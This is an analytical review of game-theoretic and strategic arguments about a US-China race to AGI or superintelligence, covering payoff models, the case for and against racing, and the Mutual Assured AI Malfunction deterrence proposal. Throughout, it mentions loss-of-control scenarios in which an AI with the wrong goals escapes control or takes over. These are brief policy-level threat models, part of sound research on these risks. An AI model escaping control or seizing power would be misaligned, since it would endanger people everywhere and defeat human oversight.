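Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American policy research organisation RAND, reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They write about AGI rather than superintelligence. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being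 first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either or both lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, which combines the likelihood and severity of all the resulting harms, including misuse and war as well as loss of control.

Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Despite the paper's title, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if this gain is more than *c*. If it is less, the race is a coordination game with the same structure as the trust game above. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. The gain is then 1.6, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 and a trust game if *c* is 2.

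The RAND model never reaches Safe Harmony, however large *c* is. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full harm, even if the careful country wins. A country can't reduce the danger by holding back alone, so it accelerates whenever it expects its rival to. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on the winner's choice, so a careful country can prevent a catastrophe by winning.

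Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds. In each one, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries collect the ordinary returns from better AI. Suppose each country keeps to one pace throughout. The careful pace is then stable if

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*]

is less than the extra return per round from going slowly together instead of accelerating alone. Take the numbers above with *c* = 1. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, going slowly has to pay only 0.07 more per round. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to pay 0.6 more. Restraint is harder to keep up when leaders think AGI is close.

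Ordinary returns may not favor going slowly. They would do so only if the slower country got higher returns during the race, for instance because customers prefer reliable systems. If the accelerating country instead sells better products and gets more military use out of its AI, the extra rounds give it more reason to accelerate.

Two countries could also agree to develop AGI slowly, with both accelerating permanently if either breaks the agreement. This can work if AGI is far off, each country can detect violations, and both do better by going slowly together than by accelerating together. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper about the United States and China, instead finds that repeated interaction strengthens the reasons to compete in a model that includes sabotage. In Root's analysis, cooperation can become possible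 once the payoffs include the growing risk of misuse and loss of control.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees with the papers discussed so far, which suggest that a bad enough catastrophe would make states hold back. Tan starts from real options theory, which economists use to study when to make an irreversible investment. Uncertainty is normally a reason to wait. But in a race to deploy AGI, Tan argues, a state gains no protection by waiting, because it would suffer just as much from its rival's failure as from its own.

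Let π be the probability that the AI is safe, *V* the value of winning, *D* the cost of ruin and *I* the cost of deploying. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the two payoffs are:

- deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*;
- coming second: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a state deploys or comes second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Deploying is better than coming second whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large *D* is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is greater than [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π. Tan calls the range of *V* between these two values the "suicide region".

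With π = 0.5, *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, a state will deploy even though it expects to be worse off than if neither state had, provided the prize is worth between 2 and 102. If the prize is worth 50, for example, the state expects −26 from deploying and −50 from letting its rival deploy. If the loss from ruin were 1,000 instead of 100, the range would be 2 to 1,002. A worse catastrophe lowers the expected payoffs from deploying and from letting the rival deploy by the same amount, so it gives neither state a reason to hold back.

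An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies this argument to Washington and Beijing. It attributes the race to states viewing guaranteed defeat as worse than probable catastrophe. In the formal model, a race can occur without that preference. In the example, the state still deploys even though defeat by a safe AI is worth 0 and ruin is worth −100.

The model depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. If both states waited, each would get 0, which is better than −26, but Tan never compares deploying with mutual waiting. Tan defends this by saying that the RAND paper describes the choice before a race begins, while in a race already under way each side takes the other's acceleration as given. That may be a fair description of the last weeks before a deployment, but it limits the conclusion to a state that already believes its rival won't stop. Mutual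 waiting could still be stable if each state believed the other would wait. Tan places the current US-China race inside the suicide region without estimating any of the model's quantities.

The cost of ruin also cancels only if both states' systems are equally safe. Tan finds that a state that thinks its own system is safer has an extra reason to go first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and calculates it as *D* multiplied by the difference in safety. If *D* is 100 and the state believes its AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 50 per cent, the premium is 10. In this case, a worse catastrophe speeds up the race. By the same formula, though, a state that thought its rival's system was safer would have a reason to hold back.

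Timing can also prevent the cancellation. In Tan's model, π rises with time spent on safety research. Suppose the prize is worth 30 and the rival would keep working until its AI had a 70 per cent chance of being safe. Coming second would then be worth −30, while deploying now at 50 per cent would be worth −36. The state would do better to wait, even though it would lose the prize.

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work and proposes changing the payoffs. The winning state could share the prize, as in Bova and colleagues' windfall clause, but in the example the loser would have to receive 49.5 per cent of it to reach the outcome that is best for both sides. Or a developer could post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys an AI without independent safety certification. Removing the incentive entirely would take collateral worth twice the loss from ruin, which Tan concedes nobody could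 post, though smaller sums would still help. Two rival governments would also need someone to hold the money who could keep it if one of them forfeited it.

### Which assumptions make the models disagree

| | If both hold back | Source of the danger | Best reply to a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Nobody builds superintelligence | The first AI, whoever builds it | Race |
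| Roussel and colleagues | One state wins safely | The winner's own haste | Race if *C* is low, pause if it is high |
| Abraham and colleagues | One state wins without the extra cost | Haste by either state | Race |
| Tan | Not considered | The first AI, whoever builds it | Race |

The dispute over whether a worse catastrophe deters states is about what each state expects the other to do. If a state believes its rival is racing, the severity of a catastrophe does not affect its decision in Tan's model with equal safety, in the RAND model or in the LessWrong post. If it believes its rival would pause, it weighs the full severity, and a severe enough catastrophe makes pausing the better choice. Tan assumes that each state believes its rival will race, while the RAND paper and the post leave that belief open.

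All three also assume that a second racer adds no danger. If each developer's AI had an independent 20 per cent chance of escaping control, two racers would face a combined risk of 36 per cent. In the trust game at the start of this section, racing together would be worth about −32 to each state, and pausing alone would still be worth −26. Each state would therefore do better to pause, whatever the other did. How realistic the combined risk is depends on whether the first superintelligence would stop all later ones, or whether two would run side by side long enough for either to escape control.

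The models also differ on the effect of a serious accident short of catastrophe. In the models of Roussel and colleagues and of RAND, such an accident could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game by convincing both governments that losing control would be worse than they had thought. Tan expects it to change little unless it leads to new rules on liability or sharing, but to speed up the race if each side concludes that only its own AI is safe.

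A race between two countries doesn't show which model is right, because governments race both in a prisoner's dilemma and in a trust game where each expects the other to race. If one government visibly stopped, the other would keep racing and win in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust game it would stop too, provided it believed that the pause was real and would last.

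## The arguments for racing and for refusing the risk

The models do not determine how bad losing the race would be, how dangerous a hurried project is, or whether a rival would pause too if one side did. People who argue for racing and people who argue against it disagree mostly about these three questions.

### The case for racing

The best-known case for racing is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay by Aschenbrenner (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. An authoritarian victory might be permanent, because a state with complete dominance could stop rivals from catching up, which they can usually do after falling behind in tanks or missiles. It could also use superintelligence to monitor and manipulate people so thoroughly that no revolt would succeed.

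If the United States halted alone, it would remove the competitor most likely to build superintelligence before China does. A Chinese laboratory could still build one and lose control of it.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, a state that controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage, every other nation's security depends on which state that is, and some rival is racing or will race. If any of these is false, there is much less reason to hurry. Kannegieter (2024) questioned the first in response to Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI as early as 2027, but this criticism predates the models of 2025 and 2026.

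Speed might also bring people new medicines and economic growth sooner. The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a strategic reason for speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. She thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when neither side knows how far the other has got, and that a faster and more open race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Kreps's proposal also requires openness, but competitors have good reasons to keep secrets.

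### When a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner agrees that controlling superintelligence is an unsolved problem and that failure could be catastrophic. He argues that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it (quoted in Rendall and colleagues) by doing extra safety work when the danger is greatest. In his view, Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

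The argument for racing is stronger because a month of safety research just before superintelligence might achieve more than a month today. Researchers could then study systems close to the dangerous ones and use them as assistants. But racing to gain time for this work succeeds only if the lead is large, the leader knows how large it is, rivals can't close it through theft, and the leader actually uses it for safety research.

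A three-month lead gives a country at most three extra months for safety work. How the country got its lead also matters. Suppose, as an illustration, that the United States would need six years to reach superintelligence carefully and three years in a hurry. If China will take four years whether or not the United States races, a racing United States has one year to spare for safety. The first superintelligence arrives after four years either way, and racing only changes who builds it. But if China would also take six years if nobody raced, and takes four only because the United States is racing, then racing leaves the world two fewer years to prepare. A country that gets its lead by slowing its rival down, for instance with export controls on chips, avoids this loss of time.

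The size of a lead is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A government that overestimates its lead may give up too much of it and fall behind, while one that underestimates it may not dare to give up any.

The lead also has to be secure, because a rival that stole a model could catch up almost at once if it had the skill and computing power to use and improve it. Aschenbrenner himself complains that American laboratories are handing China their key secrets "on a silver platter". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states.

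Using the lead to slow down may be the hardest part. If AI is improving very quickly, each week of delay gives up a lot of progress. The government must also want to slow down, and Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would have the right goals. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have diverged from the security response he expected. This is only modest evidence about a future crisis, since a government might behave differently once it believed superintelligence was close.

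### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions behind racing and argue that they are also reasons not to race. They first assume that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that to be true, capabilities would have to jump, because other states could keep up with gradual progress. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents. They also assume that governments are rational, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence could do. Without that understanding, a government would have no reason to race.

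Such a government would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid an attack, each with a problem. The government might not understand what is at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing. The rival might keep its project secret, but the enormous data centres it needs would be hard to hide. Or the government might think it still had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the rival would have little or no lead to use for safety work. Theft creates a similar problem, because the rival loses its lead if the government's spies can steal the technology, and the government has more reason to attack if they can't.

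If superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every rival army could defeat its owner's army too. To get far enough ahead of all other AI systems, it would probably have to improve extremely fast. Safety methods that worked on one version might then fail on the next, with little time to develop new ones.

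Even if the United States won the race and kept its superintelligence under control, the system would endanger the liberal democracy that the country had raced to protect. The few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. The race would also require speed and secrecy, so the public would have little chance to set limits beforehand.

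The argument works best against people who believe that superintelligence would be decisive. Someone who expects a large but temporary advantage can still want to be ahead. In their section on loss of control, Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but then conclude that the probability is high. Their reasoning shows only that the probability is higher if superintelligence is decisive than if it isn't.

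A supporter of racing could also reply that an American dictatorship is only a possibility, while a Chinese victory would certainly be authoritarian. But Katzke and Futerman compare an American victory with mutual restraint, which they think both governments would prefer if each could trust the other. That comparison is much less useful if mutual restraint is impossible.

They give an example in which a rational government still builds superintelligence. The US government believes it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control or dominate the world, and it considers these outcomes equally bad. Building therefore seems less risky than holding back, so it accepts a 10 per cent chance of disaster, which is the double-digit risk that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about.

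The result depends on treating Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. If China's system also had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, building first would be better only if loss of control were less than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Katzke and Futerman contrast the government in their example with Arthur Compton, who said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

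### Dangers that remain after winning

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a state's own interest, even if it wins. They list several ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. An AI system with the wrong goals could take over, or someone could misuse a system that obeyed its owner. A rival could start a war to prevent defeat. Repeated disruptions could bring down institutions, and people could gradually hand over power to AI systems.

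Technical work on giving AI the right goals directly addresses only the first of these dangers. The others also require laws, agreements and institutional changes, which take time however fast the technology improves. Racing leaves less time for the technical work too. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

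A supporter of racing could answer that a decisive victory would remove some of these dangers. If no rival were left, nobody would need to start a preventive war or keep up with a competitor by giving AI more power. But misuse would become more dangerous, because no other state could resist whoever controlled the system.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use four payoff tables to show how their arguments change the game. The order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers:

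| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Lone racer | Both race | Lone state that holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma. In the third row, a state never does worse by racing, and it does better if its rival races. Only the last row is a trust game, so the conclusion depends heavily on cooperation being possible and valuable. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made their case stronger by lowering the lone racer's payoff to reflect the risk that a hurried project goes wrong even without a rival.

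They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state that races may convince its rival that it has to race too. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that presenting AI as a national security contest makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely.

In their paper with Matthew Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the United States might lose a race it had provoked. They also question whether Aschenbrenner's plan could work even if the United States won. For it to work, China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States built superintelligence. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its safety rules, or overthrow the Chinese government without causing unacceptable harm.

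As an alternative, they suggest sharing safety research. No state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, and a solution found in one country could protect everyone. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The model by Stafford and colleagues gives some reason for caution, because in it a small improvement in safety can encourage states to take bigger risks. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, so restricting development might only delay it.

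### How much risk a state could accept

A simple calculation shows what it would take for racing to be in one state's interest. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose two careful states each have a 50 per cent chance of winning and no risk of catastrophe. If one of them races, its chance of winning rises to 70 per cent if no catastrophe occurs, but it adds a risk *r* of catastrophe. Victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −*C*. Racing alone is worth it if

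0.7(1 − *r*) − *Cr* > 0.5, which simplifies to *r* < 0.2/(0.7 + *C*).

The added risk must be below about 12 per cent if *C* is 1, and below about 2 per cent if *C* is 10. If racing raised the chance of winning to only 55 per cent, the limits would be about 3 per cent and 0.5 per cent.

If the rival races too, each state's chance of winning goes back to 50 per cent, but both still risk a catastrophe. If that risk is an independent 10 per cent for each hurried system, the combined risk is 19 per cent. With *C* at 1, each state's expected payoff is then about 0.22, compared with 0.5 if both were careful. This is a good argument for the two states to refuse the risk together, but it is harder to show that each should refuse it whatever the other does.

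Some people consider subjugation as bad as extinction, which makes *C* equal to 0. A lone racer could then accept a risk of up to 29 per cent. But if both states race, each still gets only about 0.41, less than the 0.5 from mutual care. In this example, mutual racing is better than mutual care only for someone who would prefer certain extinction to an even chance of victory or defeat. One reason to rank extinction below subjugation is that extinction is certainly permanent, while a dictatorship might not last.

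Others think the risk is small. Only the extra risk caused by haste matters here, so someone who thinks careful and hurried projects are about equally safe will see little reason to slow down. But thinking a catastrophe unlikely isn't enough to justify racing. If *C* is 10, a government that puts the added risk at 1 per cent gains by racing alone, while one that puts it at 5 per cent, more than twice the limit, loses.

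The hardest objection to restraint is that a careful state can't stop a careless one. If several states or companies can each build superintelligence, the least cautious may decide what happens to everyone, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse." They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, with several projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

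Whether a careful state should then race depends on how much danger it would add. Suppose a rival is already racing with a 10 per cent risk, and the careful state would add another independent 10 per cent. If *C* is 1, the careful state's expected payoff is about 0.22 if it races and 0.17 if it holds back, so it should race. If *C* is 10, the payoffs are about −1.5 and −0.7, so it should hold back, even though its rival won't. But if joining the race adds no danger, as in Tan's model with equal safety, it should race even when *C* is 10.

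### Countries that bear the risk without a say

A superintelligence that escaped control could kill people in every country, but a few governments and companies would decide whether to take that risk. The calculation above counts only the interests of the state that races. Suppose a third country would gain a tenth as much from an American victory as the United States would, so that it values an American victory at 0.1, a Chinese victory at 0 and catastrophe at −1. It benefits from an American decision to race only if the added risk is below about 2 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the United States. A country that doesn't care who wins would object to any added risk.

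Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish whether racing is in a nation's interest from whether it is morally right. If everyone's interests count equally, a state can justify racing only if its victory would be much better for the whole world. Supporters of an American race may believe that a US victory would be, and many people in allied democracies might prefer a hurried American project to a careful Chinese one. But they have not necessarily agreed to that project, and people in countries that distrust both powers may not share their preference.

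Governments have special duties to their own citizens. These duties may justify spending more on those citizens' safety, but they less clearly justify putting billions of foreigners at risk of death for a benefit those foreigners won't share.

Most third countries have few ways to affect the decision. A reading guide from Aalborg University includes the question of whether Denmark should align fully with the United States, pursue European autonomy or find a balance. None of these choices would let Denmark decide how much risk the United States takes. Taiwan has more influence because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, but it would also be one of the most likely places for a war to start.

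### Whether superintelligence would be decisive

The case for racing is much weaker if superintelligence wouldn't let one state dominate the others. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that superintelligence probably wouldn't let anyone defeat a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed country can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2 per cent of China's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

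Overcoming this kind of deterrent would take a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and Fearon doubts that either is possible. In a first strike, thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move missile submarines into large inland lakes. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a city.

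Fearon admits that his argument fails if superintelligence can do almost anything, such as controlling the minds of a country's leaders. But he thinks a race would still make little sense, because no system of accountability could make it safe to trust even one's own government with such power. Katzke and Futerman raise a similar concern about liberal democracy.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. Before modern medicine, few people could have imagined viruses, but biological warfare became a real danger. They compare humans guessing how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence will survive, but it doesn't show that a first strike would work. The specific obstacles Fearon describes are still evidence against a successful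 strike, especially by systems only somewhat more capable than people.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead. A very advanced system might defeat a country that had only today's AI, but not a country whose AI was slightly less advanced. Rivals could steal the leader's model or train their own on its answers, a method called distillation. Advancing the frontier may also become harder than catching up with it. But AI that designed better AI could widen the gap faster than rivals could close it by copying, and better security could prevent theft. If progress became that fast, however, the leader might lose control of its own system, and then no state would have the advantage.

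Given these doubts, a state should accept much less risk. In the earlier example with *C* at 1, suppose defeat is worth 0.8 instead of 0, because the loser keeps its independence and can catch up. The highest acceptable risk for a lone racer then falls from about 12 to 2 per cent.

Doubts that AI would give one state a decisive advantage are less reassuring about the danger from an uncontrolled AI. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening cities that an enemy government wants to protect, and an uncontrolled AI might not care about any city. Fearon has no settled view on AI systems that act for themselves, but he expects advanced AI to make biological weapons easier for terrorists to develop. AI could therefore cause a global catastrophe even if it were too weak to give one state control of the world.

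Fearon's argument may also have little effect on governments that don't believe it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, emphasises that leaders act on what they expect the technology to do. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may still race, or attack the rival to prevent it.

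## Sabotage and preventive attack against a rival who is ahead

A government that fears its rival will reach superintelligence first can try to stop the rival instead of outrunning it. Rendall and colleagues point out that writers since Thucydides have seen shifts in the balance of power as a cause of war. Such a war can start even if both sides would rather keep the peace. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. If they fought today, the state that is falling behind would expect to get 50, minus 15 in losses from the war, for a total of 35. In a few years, its rival will be strong enough to leave it with only 10, so it does better by fighting now. Both would do better still if the rival kept sharing equally, but once the rival is stronger, it has no reason to keep a promise to do so. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

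Superintelligence would make such promises even harder to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that Russia, for example, would trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers whether the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but thinks Washington may not want to limit itself in this way.

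Attacking makes most sense for a state that can't catch up. China can hope to copy or steal American models, while Russia has little chance of competing, so Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a follower that falls far enough behind gives up, which makes the race safer, but the states in that model can't attack each other. Export controls that left China with no hope of catching up could give it a stronger reason for sabotage.

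### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the United States and China to threaten each other's most dangerous AI projects. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction. In their view, a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, so no great power would wait for the rival to finish building it.

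*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of escalating responses, with a chance for the other side to back down at each step. A state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage of a rival's AI training, and could then move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons why frontier projects are vulnerable. The data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project would take time and money that its developers could otherwise spend on getting ahead. A government that expects its rivals to wreck a project before it is finished has less reason to start it.

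The threat is meant mainly to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion is the most plausible path to dominance and also a plausible way to lose control, so deterring it would reduce both dangers. They hope the standoff will last for some years, until inspections and agreements can replace it.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the original paper doesn't make clear whether it is predicting this standoff or recommending it. Delaney later worked out what the prediction requires:

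- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence;
- it responds with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months;
- the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

He puts the first step at about 70 per cent and each of the others at about 60 per cent, given the ones before it. Multiplying these gives a combined chance of about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's estimates, but the combined chance is low even though he thinks each step is more likely than not.

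### Drawing a line and seeing a rival cross it

To deter a rival, a state needs a line that the rival must cross to reach superintelligence, and it needs to notice the crossing in time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that a recursion is such a line. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he calls it roughly the last point at which a state could still react, and says that some people expect it to happen too fast for anyone to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years.

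A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a recursion may already be visible, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering. General progress makes the problem worse, because a company that trains a better programming model for its customers will probably also get a better AI researcher, even if it never decided to build one.

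Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and this seems to deter rivals even though nobody knows exactly how much damage would trigger such a response. But a vague threat is harder to obey when it covers automating research, which is ordinary business for an AI company, than when it covers attacking a power grid, which is clearly hostile.

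Even if the line were precise, it would be hard to tell from abroad whether a rival had crossed it. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a finished model can become much more capable with further training or better tools. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

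Hendrycks and Khoja think the governments' spies can supply enough information at first. Delaney also expects China to follow American progress closely, but notes that many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore know what American laboratories were doing and not consider it a threat.

Poor information could also start an unnecessary war. Michael Mazarr of RAND and his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity. Mazarr repeats the warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. The fear does come from the race, but a government that has publicly threatened to attack may find it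 harder to wait for better information.

MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Both are easier to observe than a model's abilities. But states would give up or delay many benefits of advanced AI. A government would also have to threaten attacks long before the danger was obvious, which could make the threat harder to believe.

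### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Sabotage may only delay superintelligence. MIRI points out that developers who discover tampering can go back to an earlier version of their model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think far less would be enough, because the computing power for frontier projects is concentrated in a few places.

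Whether the prospect of delay deters a state from pursuing an AI programme depends on what the state would lose by trying. Rehman and his colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of ending a programme. A state that starts one anyway has a 20 per cent chance of success, while a state that gives up has none. If losing the programme is the only penalty, the state might as well try.

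MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment that extends beyond the AI project, such as attacks on unrelated targets, which carry a much greater risk of escalation. It concedes that the prospect of wasting an enormous investment might still deter a cautious government.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down. If it also refused inspections and ignored the first acts of sabotage, other states would learn that it was making a bid for dominance and could prepare. This is a weaker claim than the original one, that no state would dare to make such a bid.

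### Whether nuclear powers would fight over data centres

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a major direct war, and critics of MAIM doubt that data centres would cause the first one. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be even more dangerous for the attacker. Chinese leaders might therefore decide that accepting an American superintelligence is less risky than attacking.

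Whether to attack depends on how sure leaders are of the harm they would prevent. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 per cent chance that an American project will end in China's subjugation, and a 40 per cent chance that an attack would stop the project. Attacking then lowers the chance of subjugation by 20 percentage points. If nuclear war would be four times as bad as subjugation, the attack is worth it only if it raises the risk of nuclear war by less than 5 percentage points. If Beijing were certain of subjugation without an attack, the limit would be 10 percentage points.

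Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments understand the stakes. They say Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so the comparison gives little reason to think that Washington or Beijing would attack the other. Iran did bomb Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but that was part of a conflict already under way.

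Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, examine three ways in which the pressure to attack could lead to war over AGI. They conclude that war is unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The state most tempted to attack might therefore be the winner of the race, which would have a lead to defend and perhaps better weapons to defend it with. Discussions of MAIM mostly concern attacks by the state that is behind.

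The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma raised by this research, which is that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Advisers who convince a president that superintelligence would decide the balance of power may also be giving that president a reason to launch a preventive attack. Keeping leaders ignorant is a poor solution because it would give them less reason to take precautions with their own country's AI.

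### Taiwan

A war could also begin over Taiwan's chips, because the American lead in AI depends partly on them. If China expected that lead to become permanent, it could gain by cutting off the supply, even if this hurt its own industry somewhat. A blockade or invasion would disrupt American AI development without an attack on American soil.

Cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan would do little to stop a project that was nearly finished, because existing data centres would keep running. Beijing's motive to do so would be strongest years earlier, while the United States still needed large numbers of new chips. New factories elsewhere would make Taiwan a less useful target, but building them could also give Beijing a reason to act before they opened.

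AI would still be only one of several factors in a decision about Taiwan. China's claim to the island is much older than the AI race, and an invasion could draw in the US military. MIRI uses Taiwan as an example of deterrence with a deliberately vague threat, since Washington doesn't say exactly how it would respond to an attack. The threat seems more believable than one over data centres because an invasion would be unmistakable.

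A war over Taiwan that started for other reasons could also spread to AI infrastructure. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on such infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. The usual argument that nuclear powers won't go to war over data centres would be much weaker, because the two countries would already be at war.

### Whether the threat makes developers more careful

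The threat of sabotage favours caution only if a hurried project is no more likely to survive than a careful one. Suppose a state could reach superintelligence in 12 months by cutting corners or in 24 months with care. If its rival needed 18 months to find and destroy the project, only the hurried version would finish in time. If the rival needed 6 months, neither would, and the state would gain nothing by hurrying.

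Mazarr argues that a state could prevent a rival's strike by reaching superintelligence first, which is a strong reason to hurry. The Lowy Institute article similarly warns of pressure to launch an unfinished, unsafe AGI system before the rival deploys one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the opposite, because they believe states could detect and disrupt a recursion in time. The disagreement is therefore partly about how fast a recursion would be. A state under threat would probably gain by hurrying if a recursion took weeks, but other states would have much more time to stop it if it took years.

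A state must also believe that its rival will leave it alone if it holds back. If the rival would attack any large data centre, a developer gains no protection from avoiding the most dangerous research. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China limited its own AI development in return. He expects escalation if China instead sabotages American projects while racing ahead with its own.

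Protecting AI projects can make this kind of restraint harder. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hides its AI progress, hardens its data centres and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed lines. Secrecy would make it harder for China to tell whether the United States was being careful.

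Delaney says that supporters of MAIM might want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and might stop short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could see what they were doing. But weaker security also makes models easier to steal, and a stolen model could end up with someone who takes no precautions.

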